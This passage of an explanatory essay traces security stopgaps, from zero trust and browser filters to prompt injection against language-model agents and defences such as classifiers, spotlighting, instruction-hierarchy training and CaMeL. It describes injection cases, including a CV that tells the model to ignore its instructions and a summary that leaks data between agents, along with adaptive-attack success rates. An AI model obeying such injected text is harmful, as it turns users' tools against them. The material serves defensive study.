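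Gonçalves and colleagues recommend that exceptions at least expire unless somebody renews them, and expire automatically if nobody uses them. They also reject simply waiting for teams to modernise. Daigle had preferred workarounds that disappear by themselves as better technology spreads, but the last workarounds at Google did not go away on their own.

### A government sets a deadline

In May 2021 President Biden ordered US federal agencies to plan a move to zero trust. *Moving the U.S. Government Toward Zero Trust Cybersecurity Principles* (Young, 2022) then set goals for them to reach by the end of September 2024. Staff were to log in to applications rather than networks, using methods that resist fake login pages. Agencies had to treat every application as if it were exposed to the Internet, and could not trust a request more because of the network it came from.

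Agencies had a firmer deadline for building the new protections than for removing the old ones. Young wanted them to remove network logins "eventually" but gave no date. They had to start dividing their perimeters into isolated parts by the deadline, but they did not have to finish. The Office of Management and Budget's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* describes the aim as a shared baseline of early maturity at the start of a multi-year process.

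Young did give agencies a deadline for removing one old security measure. They had a year to drop rules that made staff change their passwords regularly or include special characters, because such rules were known to produce weaker passwords. She also foresaw that a stopgap could crowd out modernisation. Some products give users temporary credentials for old systems that cannot support modern logins. She allowed agencies to use these products where modernisation was difficult, but told them not to do so routinely in place of modernising systems that needed it.

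Outside government, adoption seems patchy. ISC2's *Zero Trust Policy and Real World Working Practices* (2025) cites a survey of a thousand technology and security professionals in the United States and Canada, in which only 29% of organisations used identity-based access as their main approach to zero trust. Tailscale, which commissioned the survey, sells software for controlling network access and benefits if companies think they are behind. The figure also doesn't show how many of the other 71% had a workable replacement for their perimeter.

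### The perimeter becomes a target

When companies kept their perimeters, attackers went after the perimeter devices. A firewall or VPN gateway has to be reachable from the Internet, and a modern one runs far more code than the firewalls Bellovin defended in 1994, so it has more room for flaws.

In Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, attackers targeted VPNs and other network-edge devices in 22% of the cases where they exploited a software flaw, up from 3% a year earlier. SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances* reports that organisations fully repaired only about 54% of the edge-device flaws during the year, and took a median of 32 days to do so.

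Edge devices made up 22% of the breaches that began with an exploited flaw. Those breaches were about 20% of all breaches that year, so edge devices accounted for roughly 0.22 × 0.20, or 4.4%, of the total. Exploitation had risen by 34%, which means it began around 15% of breaches the previous year, when edge devices accounted for about 0.45% of the total. These rough estimates suggest that edge devices' share of all breaches rose nearly tenfold.

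Organisations fixed a larger share of edge-device flaws than the 38% that Verizon found for all the flaws in CISA's catalogue that year, so they were not neglecting these devices in particular. But a flaw in an edge device is especially serious for a company whose internal machines trust everything that gets past it.

On 5 February 2026 CISA responded with Binding Operational Directive 26-02. It concerns edge devices that have reached the end of support, which CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) defines as the point when the manufacturer stops looking for defects and issuing security updates. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA shifts federal cyber security landscape with sweeping mandate* summarises the deadlines, shown here with the dates they imply:

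| Deadline | What agencies have to do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Update unsupported software on edge devices to a supported version, if there is one and the update would not disrupt critical work |
| 3 months (May 2026) | Report which of their devices are on CISA's list of unsupported models |
| 12 months (February 2027) | Remove the listed devices whose support has ended by then, and extend the inventory to all unsupported devices and those within a year of losing support |
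| 18 months (August 2027) | Remove all the unsupported edge devices they have identified |
| 24 months (February 2028) | Have a continuous process for finding such devices and removing them before support ends |

The directive binds only federal civilian agencies. It exempts industrial control equipment and cloud services that agencies buy through the government's approval programme, FedRAMP.

This is a true exit condition, with a stated event, a date and somebody to check compliance, but it applies only to individual devices. HSToday's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Strengthen Edge Device Security* reports that agencies are to replace unsupported equipment with supported equipment as needed, so an agency can meet every deadline and still have as many firewalls as before. The manufacturer also decides when support ends, which is the event that triggers replacement. The directive makes the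 perimeter safer but leaves it to the zero trust policy to address whether agencies still need one.

### Making the unsafe version impossible to write

Google's programmers succeeded more completely against cross-site scripting, an attack that runs malicious code in visitors' browsers. Encoding the text that visitors submit prevents it, but a large website has thousands of places where a programmer can forget to do it.

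*Securing the Tangled Web* (Kern, 2014) describes how Google stopped relying on programmers to remember to encode untrusted text before putting it into a web page. Programming languages sort values into types, such as numbers and text, and a compiler rejects a program that uses the wrong type. Google's engineers created a separate type for text that is safe to put into a web page. Only a small set of functions can create a value of this type, and each one encodes its input or otherwise ensures it is harmless. The functions that build pages accept only this type, so a program that passes a visitor's comment straight to the page does not compile.

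The same method works for database commands. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), a book by Google engineers, describes a type that programmers can build only from text fixed in the source code. In the phone-directory example, the programmer can write the command with a question mark in it, but cannot paste in Ada's name, which is not in the source code, and so has to send it as a parameter. Because the compiler rejects any query that doesn't use the safe type, a reviewer of a program with 500 queries can check the few functions that create that type instead of checking the escaping in every query.

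Kern reported a large fall in script-injection bugs in the projects that adopted these interfaces. There was no comparison group, and Google was improving other defences at the same time. But the mechanism is strong evidence that the interfaces contributed, since a program containing any of a whole class of mistakes can no longer be built.

A compiler cannot check everything, because scripts in the visitor's browser assemble much of a modern page. Trusted Types, which Chrome has supported since 2020, applies the same rule in the browser. A website turns it on by sending an instruction with its pages. Browser functions that could turn text into running code then accept only special objects created by the site's own approved functions, instead of ordinary text. A site can first use a mode that reports violations without blocking them, much as Google did with its employees' computers. The protection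 depends on how well the approved functions are written, and a programmer in a hurry can write one that approves everything.

### Chrome withdraws a filter

From 2010, Chrome also had a stopgap for cross-site scripting called the XSS Auditor. It compared each page with the request that had produced it. If a script in the page also appeared in the request, the Auditor assumed an attacker had planted it through a malicious link and stopped the script from running. Website owners did not have to do anything.

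Attackers found many ways to alter a script so that the two copies no longer matched. The Auditor also let an attacker block one of a site's own scripts by copying it into a link, and sometimes learn what was on a private page by observing whether anything had been blocked. Chrome's developers kept fixing such leaks and finding others.

In 2018 Eduardo Vela Nava, a Google security engineer, proposed removing the Auditor, the browser's script-injection filter. His team had examined three months of Google's internal script-injection bugs that triggered the Auditor and had found a way around it for every one. He also said it was hard to persuade developers to fix a bug when the browser reported that it had stopped the attack. This is unusually direct testimony that a stopgap was crowding out repairs, and it comes from people whose job was to get the bugs fixed. However, he did not count the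 repairs that developers had delayed or refused.

Chrome's developers removed the XSS Auditor in version 78, in October 2019, because it did little good and some harm. No single fix had replaced it, and website owners still had to encode their pages correctly. Trusted Types, which arrived the following year, mainly addresses scripts that mishandle text inside the browser, whereas the Auditor looked for text that a server had copied from a request.

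### New code in safer languages

Android, Google's operating system for phones, offers the clearest before-and-after figures. Much of it is written in C and C++, languages in which overlong input can spill into other parts of memory. For years Google limited the damage with stopgaps, isolating risky programs from the rest of the phone and making memory errors harder to exploit. In about 2019 it also began writing more new code in languages that prevent most such errors, including Rust, whose compiler checks how a program uses memory.

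| Year | Memory-safety flaws found in Android | Share of all Android flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 35% |
| 2024 | | 24% |
| 2025 | | Below 20% |

Google did this without rewriting most of the old code. *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (Vander Stoep and Rebert, 2024) explains that flaws are concentrated in new code, because people gradually find and fix those in old code. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system contains 500 hidden flaws. Engineers find and fix a fifth of them each year, but new code adds another 100, so the total stays at 500. If new code stops adding flaws, engineers find 100 in the first year, 80 in the second and 33 in the sixth, without rewriting any of the old code.

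In *Rust in Android* (2025), Vander Stoep estimated that Android's Rust code had about a thousand times fewer memory-safety flaws per line than its C and C++ code. The estimate was based on a single flaw in about five million lines of Rust, which engineers caught before release, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but chance could hardly explain a difference that large. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws.

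The one flaw was in a part of the Rust code where the programmer had switched off some of the compiler's checks. Android's hardened memory allocator, an older protection that Google had kept, would have stopped an attacker from exploiting the flaw. The allocator had become defence in depth, a second layer of protection behind Rust's own checks.

### The stopgaps nobody remembers

Histories of security are full of old stopgaps because few people write about the ones that were removed. Suppose a company adds 100 temporary filters every January, removes 75 of them by December, and never removes the rest. After 20 years, it has removed 1,500 of the 2,000 filters it added. An auditor would find only the remaining 500, with an average age of about ten years, and could easily conclude that temporary filters are never removed.

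Studies of programmers' notes avoid part of this problem. Programmers often leave comments marking code as a temporary hack or something to fix later, and a project's records show when each comment was added and removed. Maldonado, Abdalkareem and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, tracked such comments in five large open-source Java projects. Programmers had removed about three quarters of them on average, though the share varied widely between projects. The median time to removal ranged from 18 to 173 days across the projects. Programmers often removed their own comments, which fits the view that a stopgap becomes harder to remove once its author moves on.

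These figures probably make programmers look a little too diligent. The medians cover only comments that somebody removed, so they leave out the quarter that nobody removed. Removing a comment also doesn't always mean fixing the code. Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018), in *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a Real Removal?*, found that 20 to 50% of the removals were accidental, because programmers had deleted the whole surrounding passage. Most of the comments had nothing to do with security, and a programmer can change a line of code much more easily than a company can retire a firewall. Even so, the figures are good evidence against the saying that nothing is as permanent as a temporary fix, since most temporary code is gone within months and only a minority stays.

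### Does it take a single owner?

| Stopgap | Presented as temporary? | Better fix available? | What kept it in place | Evidence that it delayed the fix | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's privileged network | No | Yes, after years of work | Programs that relied on it | None from Google | Google |
| Unsupported federal edge devices | No | Supported devices, and zero trust in the longer run | Cost of replacement | None | Agencies, under CISA's orders |
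| Encoding page text by hand at Google | No | Yes, once Google had built safe types | Existing code and habit | None measured | Google |
| Chrome's XSS Auditor | No | Yes, correct encoding by each website | Hope that it stopped some attacks | Testimony from Google's security staff | Chrome's developers |
| Android's memory protections | No | Yes, for new code | Old C and C++ code, and continuing usefulness | None | Google, which kept them |

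Apart from the federal devices, every case in the table belongs to Google, which controls its own defaults. It could decide which network a new laptop joined, which programs compiled and what Chrome did with a suspicious page. This control may explain the successes, because a single owner can change a default for everybody at once, while the owners of millions of separate websites each have to be persuaded.

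The earlier cases show that this explanation is incomplete, because an owner who controls a default can use it to keep a stopgap as well as to remove one. WordPress's developers also control their default, but they cannot stop adding backslashes, because other people's plugins depend on them. PHP's developers faced a similar danger with magic quotes and removed the feature anyway. The payment card industry's council has one of the most powerful defaults, and used it to make a filter compulsory.

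Who depends on the stopgap also seems to matter. Chrome could drop the Auditor easily because websites worked without it. Many people and programs depended on Google's network, but they were Google's own, so the company could find them, give them a replacement and set a date for the switch. WordPress can do little of this for plugins whose authors may have stopped maintaining them. Even Google's own migration stalled when the company stopped paying for the work, although it was still in control.

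The sample is also biased towards this explanation. Google's engineers publish accounts of projects that succeeded, and a company that controlled its defaults and gave up halfway would have little reason to write about it. SQL injection seems to have declined across websites even though no single owner controlled the defaults, as many separate makers of programming tools adopted safer ones. A single owner is therefore not necessary, although without one the change took more than a decade of break-ins.

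## 2022 to 2026: filters against prompt injection

By the time SQL injection had become rare in websites, programmers were building a similar flaw into software that used large language models. A large language model is a program that continues a text, called the prompt, and a developer gives it a job by describing the job in the prompt. David C of the NCSC gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score whether a CV meets the company's requirements. The prompt contains both the developer's instructions and the applicant's CV, so an applicant can hide a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model does so, it has treated the applicant's data as a command. This attack is called prompt injection, and it works even though the applicant has no access to the recruiter's system.

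The worst result here is an undeserved interview. An agent could do more harm because it can also send email, browse or run code. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

In September 2022 Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, was supposed to translate a sentence but followed an instruction inside the sentence instead. The next day the programmer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed calling this prompt injection after SQL injection, because in both cases a program joins trusted instructions and untrusted text into one string. The company Preamble had already reported the flaw privately to OpenAI in May, according to its *Declassifying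 the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*.

Willison hoped for a fix like the parameterised query, with one slot for instructions and others for data, but did not know whether anybody could build it. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already accepted instructions and input separately, and attacks through the input still worked. In April 2023 Willison added that such a fix looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the current design of language models.

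### Screening, marking and training

Without that fix, developers have relied on three main kinds of protection. One is a classifier, a separate model that sorts incoming text into harmless and suspicious. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* lists five protections added to its Gemini models, starting with classifiers and including asking the user for confirmation. Like a web application firewall, a classifier leaves the system behind it unchanged, so a developer can add one quickly.

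A classifier works only if injected text differs recognisably from ordinary text, and often it doesn't. A request to transfer fifty dollars to a certain account is harmless when the user types it but an attack when it appears in a document the user wanted summarised. A strict classifier therefore blocks a lot of legitimate material. *AutoDojo*, a benchmark from June 2026, tested the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro with and without a classifier called PIGuard. The classifier cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from under 10% to zero, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. When *AutoDojo* adapted its attacks to the classifier, 8.2% succeeded, a higher rate than the fixed attacks had achieved without the classifier.

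Developers can also mark untrusted text before the model receives it. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three methods developed at Microsoft. Delimiting puts special symbols at the start and end of the document. Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so a line of a CV might become `Ten^years^of^experience`. Encoding rewrites the whole document in a standard code that a capable model can read. In each case, the developer explains the marking in the model's instructions and tells it not to obey anything in the marked text.

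Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested spotlighting on 1,000 documents containing simple attacks meant to make the model reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, delimiting cut the attacks' success rate by about half, datamarking cut it from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. GPT-3.5 Turbo performed worse on ordinary tasks when the text was encoded, but the stronger GPT-4 did not. The researchers advised against relying on delimiting, because an attacker who learns the symbols can insert them too.

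Spotlighting depends on the model following the developer's instruction to ignore commands in the marked text. That instruction is in the same prompt as the attack, and nothing forces the model to follow it instead of the attack.

A third approach changes the model itself. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by their source (*The Instruction Hierarchy*, 2024). The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, then any text from tools such as a web browser. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction that fits the higher ones, such as a user's request that a car dealer's chatbot speak Spanish. If a lower-ranking instruction conflicts with a higher one, the training example usually shows the answer the model would have given without seeing the lower one. The researchers treated every instruction in web pages and other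 tool results as one to ignore.

The trained model resisted attacks much better, including some types that were not in its training data, but it also refused some harmless requests. This kind of training assumes that what a model learns from known attacks carries over to attacks nobody has tried yet.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection may mislead

In December 2025 David C warned that the name "prompt injection" encourages security professionals to expect the wrong remedy. A database handles commands and data differently, so programmers can keep them apart with parameterised queries. A language model processes only tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token from all the previous ones. It processes the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's CV in the same way. Classifiers, marking and training are attempts to add a distinction that the model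 itself does not enforce, and nobody knows of an equivalent to the parameterised query that would enforce it.

Later research supports this argument. Prompts label which text comes from the user and which comes from, say, a web page. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that a model's internal representation of who is speaking depends on how the text sounds rather than on its label. Attacks that exploited this succeeded 60% of the time against leading models, and the degree of confusion inside the model predicted, before it produced any output, whether an attack would succeed. These results cover only the models tested, so a different design might do better.

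David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but David C argues that a language model will always carry some risk of being tricked. He therefore advises organisations to make attacks less likely and less damaging, mainly by restricting what the system can do, and not to use a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

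The post also warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and advises them to prefer suppliers who understand how their product reduces the risk. David C is especially doubtful about lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. The blocked-word lists of the 1990s had the same weakness, but programmers then could use parameterised queries instead. David C fears that developers will build language models into most applications without planning for prompt injection, and that a wave of breaches like the one around 2010 will follow.

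If David C is right, there is no known fix inside the model for filters to displace. Filters could still reduce the effort that goes into looking for one.

### What a structural fix would require

The same comparison can support the more hopeful view that filters and marking will give way to a structural fix, as escaping did for databases. Wallace and colleagues leaned towards this view in 2024. They pointed out that operating systems had solved a similar problem with privilege levels, and that programmers had solved SQL injection by no longer treating user input as a privileged instruction. They presented their hierarchy as the equivalent for language models. But their training only makes a model less likely to follow an injected instruction, whereas a parameterised query prevents a database from ever following one.

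The hopeful view holds only if someone can build a model in which the source of a text limits its effect, whatever the text says. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) takes a step in this direction. Earlier methods marked the privilege level of text only where it entered the model, and the signal might weaken as it passed through the model's layers. The newer method also supplies the signal inside those layers. This is closer to a real boundary, but the model still has to learn from examples how to use the signal, so it isn't guaranteed to do so against an unfamiliar attack.

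A strict boundary between instructions and data would also have to leave agents useful. A database never needs to carry out an instruction entered in a customer's name field, but people do ask agents to deal with whatever an email requests. *AutoDojo* tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no added defence, on simulated banking tasks that left different amounts to the agent's discretion. Attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time on the most open-ended tasks and 13.9% of the time on fully specified ones. On an open-ended task, following instructions in the data may be part of the job, so a model that could never follow them would be safe but unable to finish the work.

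Developers would still have to adopt such a model, and they took more than a decade to adopt parameterised queries. David C says only that prompt injection "may never" have a complete fix, so the two views are compatible in principle. The pessimistic view has better support for now, because four years after Willison asked for separate slots, nobody has shown how to make them secure.

### When attackers can adapt

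Microsoft tested spotlighting against a fixed collection of simple attacks, and many other defences were tested the same way. In October 2025, a group including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind showed that such tests are a poor guide to how well a defence resists a determined attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) examined 12 published defences, which used special instructions and marking, training against known attacks, classifiers, or detectors that depend on a secret the attacker isn't supposed to know. Some of the 12 were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user, rather than a third party, tries to get forbidden output.

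The researchers let automated attackers revise their attempts in response to each defence, with plenty of computing power, and also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them:

| Defence | Type | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
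|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marking | About 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |

PIGuard performed best of the four classifiers, but 71% of the attacks still got past it. The human testers together succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while an automated attacker succeeded in 69% of them.

The researchers gave their attackers repeated attempts and feedback, in some cases including the classifier's confidence score. A job applicant might get one attempt and never learn why it failed, so these figures do not mean that 95% of doctored CVs would fool a recruiter's system that used spotlighting. The researchers also deliberately did not study how much effort each defence would require of an attacker. Nasr and colleagues consider classifiers "useful—but limited", because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Their results mainly undermine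 the original tests. In the earlier cost example, an owner who uses only old attacks to measure b, the share of losses a protection prevents, will probably overestimate it.

Willison had worried about repeated attempts from the start, writing in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that if a protection worked in 99% of cases, somebody would eventually find a case where it failed. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 200 attempts would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

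Real attempts are not independent, because some situations are much harder to attack than others. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for its February 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical display without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 86% after ten tries, but the measured figure after 200 was 78.6%. Safeguards lowered that figure only to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, all the attacks failed even without safeguards.

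### How well current models resist

Newer models do much better against the attacks that worked on older ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

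OpenAI then trained a model to attack its other models, and used the attacks to train GPT-5.6. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack in a dataset from such a competition. When the attacking model made new attempts in the same scenarios, fewer than 4% succeeded, even without filters outside the model. The researchers nevertheless wrote that robustness "remains far from solved". According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5's browser agents in 129 test scenarios, and that in a more general test the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

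Other tests from autumn 2026 are less encouraging. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tried attacks on web-browsing agents in 1,024 tasks, first in their original form and then with up to 64 attempts per task. The results for four of its seven models were:

| Model | Original attack succeeded | Succeeded after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
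| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |

The original attacks succeeded least often against GPT-5.5, but the adapted attacks succeeded much more often against it than against Sonnet 5, so a buyer who compared only the first column would choose the wrong model. Many of the successful attacks affected only the agent's answer. When the attacker needed the agent to change something in an application, the success rates after adaptation were lower, at 7.90% for Sonnet 5 and 28.52% for GPT-5.5.

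The attacker's goal also affects the results. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared standard attacks with attacks whose goal was close to what the user had asked for. Within three attempts, standard attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.5% against Claude Opus 5. Attacks that steered the agent to a similar but incorrect result succeeded 32.4% and 7.5% of the time. When the goal was close to the user's request but harmful, the rates were 5.7% and 2.8%. Some of a model's apparent resistance may therefore come from recognising suspicious requests rather than from firmly separating data from instructions.

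Google DeepMind tested that separation more directly in November 2026. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) used harmless goals, such as making an agent record a blood-pressure reading while the user was booking a tutor. Since the action did not look dangerous, the model had to ignore the instruction because it came from the wrong source.

Against the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 87 of 100 scenarios when the attacker had 150 attempts, and in 66 when the attacker had all 320. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each resisted in only one scenario when the attacker had all 320 attempts. The researchers had switched off Google's filters outside the models, so these figures don't measure how well the complete Gemini product would resist attacks.

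The same defence was also weaker against a more capable attacker. When the less capable Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios within 150 attempts. That number fell to 87 only when another copy of Gemini 4 Argon ran the attack. A defence that passes every test today may therefore fail once attackers have a better model. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that prompt injection is "quite far from solved" and recommend defence in depth instead of relying on training alone.

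### Vassilev's proof

Better training may keep reducing these success rates, but Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that no fixed set of protections can bring them to zero. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which the journal IEEE Security & Privacy published in May 2026, sets out his proof. It extends the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable.

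Vassilev assumes that an AI system and its guardrails work entirely by computation. A policy determines which prompts are unacceptable. The guardrails, including any safety training, act as a checker that receives a statement and a possible proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. At first, Vassilev also assumes that prompts can be any length. There are then infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because an attacker can always lengthen one by adding harmless text.

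The main step follows a version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

1. Choose a large number n. For an unacceptable prompt x, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement must therefore be true for infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
3. Write a program that searches through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs. As soon as the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some x, the program outputs that x and stops.
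4. Writing the number n takes only about log₂ n bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed length. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
5. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than n bits would have output x, and the statement about x would be false. The checker can therefore never accept a proof of it for any prompt, although it is true for infinitely many.

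For example, if n is a million, writing it takes 20 bits. If the rest of the search program takes 10,000 bits, the program is about a hundred times shorter than the statement allows.

Real models accept only prompts of limited length, so in principle somebody could list every possible prompt. Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for this case, and points out that testing all those prompts would take more resources than Earth has.

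The theorem shows that a checker cannot prove certain true statements about how long a program must be to output a prompt. This does not directly imply Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will get past any guardrails, because a filter can block a prompt without knowing anything about the shortest program that would produce it. For example, a finite filter that rejected every prompt would stop every attack, though it would be useless. To rule out a perfect filter, the theorem would have to account for the legitimate prompts that the filter must accept. Vassilev's conclusion may well be right for useful systems, because people can express the same intention in countless ways, but the experiments with adaptive attackers are better evidence for it than the theorem.

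Even if every set of guardrails has a hole, the proof doesn't show how hard it would be to find one. It would apply equally to a system that a teenager could break in a minute and to one that would take a government a hundred years. That difference matters more to an agent's owner than whether a successful attack exists.

### Maintenance without an end date

In a June 2026 NIST press release about the proof, Vassilev says developers can't patch a language model "and then expect to be OK forever". NIST advises organisations to have teams constantly looking for new attacks, to keep updating their guardrails against what those teams find, and to prepare to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford.

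Some companies already work this way. Google says in a post about its Workspace office software that it is continuously finding new attacks and improving its defences, and OpenAI plans to keep training stronger attacking and defending models against each other. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* quotes Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password-manager company 1Password, who wants every change to a model, prompt or agent to trigger a set of test attacks automatically. Willison had already written in 2022 that developers would have to start again on their protections each time they upgraded the model, because a new version might interpret prompts differently.

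NIST wants owners to keep spending so that their guardrails stay effective as attackers adapt, and it gives no point at which they can stop. An owner could still decide in advance when to remove an individual filter. For example, if a new model resisted adaptive attacks just as well with its classifier switched off, the owner could remove the classifier and recover the useful work it had been blocking. But somebody would have to run that test, and repeat it when attackers got better models.

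## 2025 to 2026: limiting what agents can do, and whether filters are becoming fixed

The owner of an agent can also assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and limit what the agent can do then. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) proposed that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They doubted that a general-purpose agent could reliably meet this standard while it and its filters depend on the current kind of language model, so they looked for narrower agents that could meet it and still do useful work.

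### An email assistant under CaMeL

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on an idea from Simon Willison and uses two language models. The privileged model plans the work but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. An ordinary program called the interpreter carries out the plan.

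Suppose a user asks an email assistant to find Bob's address in recent emails and tell him the meeting is at three. The privileged model might write this plan, adapted from an example by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*:

```
emails = read_recent_emails()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", emails)
send_email(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

1. The privileged model writes the plan from the user's request and a description of the available tools. It has not seen any emails.
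2. The interpreter runs the first line and stores the emails. It tags them with where they came from and who may read them.
3. The quarantined model reads the emails and returns an address. The address inherits its tag from the emails.
4. Before sending the message, the interpreter runs a security policy. This is a short function that examines the tool, the values passed to it and their tags, and then allows or denies the action.

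If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the quarantined model may try to follow it. But that model can't send anything, and the plan has no step that forwards mail.

The attacker could instead trick the quarantined model into returning the stranger's address as Bob's. The plan would then send the message to the wrong person, and only the tags could prevent this. A policy that rejected every address found in an email would stop the attack, but it would also block the user's request. The owner would probably have to let the user confirm the address.

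Like a parameterised query, CaMeL sets the command before the untrusted text arrives. The model is as easy to fool as before, but injected text can no longer add an action to the plan, so CaMeL is an underlying fix for that class of attack. It gives less protection to the content of an action. If the user asks the assistant to email today's schedule to a boss, text hidden in a calendar entry could still change what the email says.

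Nikolaou and colleagues point out another weakness in CaMeL, which checks each action only when the plan reaches it. A plan to disconnect a suspicious computer might run through a long analysis and then fail at the last step because nobody had approved the disconnection. Their extension checks the whole plan before it starts and has the model repair it if a required step is missing.

### What CaMeL costs

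Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in teams of agents, where an orchestrator takes the user's request and passes jobs to specialists, such as one agent for email and another for files. They adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 goals for attackers, by dividing its tools among the specialists. They then ran 949 attacks against each of five models under three arrangements, with these success rates:

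| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL also protecting messages between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When each agent ran CaMeL, the few attacks that succeeded all exploited the messages between agents. In one demonstration, researchers asked a team of agents to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicants' database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. This instruction never reached the orchestrator's planning model, but the orchestrator pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a line to its plan that emailed the data out.

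The orchestrator had pasted data into a command, which is the mistake behind SQL injection. The third arrangement uses a similar remedy to the one for SQL injection. Agents send instructions and data separately, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that contains text from a tool.

No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but these attacks were not adapted to the model. The adapted attacks in *BrowseSafe++* succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 65% of tasks, so the result doesn't show that strong models can do without a design like CaMeL. The zeros in the last column are more reassuring because CaMeL's design explains them. However, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without security policies, so they tested the fixed plan but not the tags.

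The tags also have a known gap. Suppose a plan sets a reply to "no" and changes it to "yes" if an email mentions a deadline. If the email doesn't, the reply stays "no" and can keep its trusted tag, even though it depended on the email.

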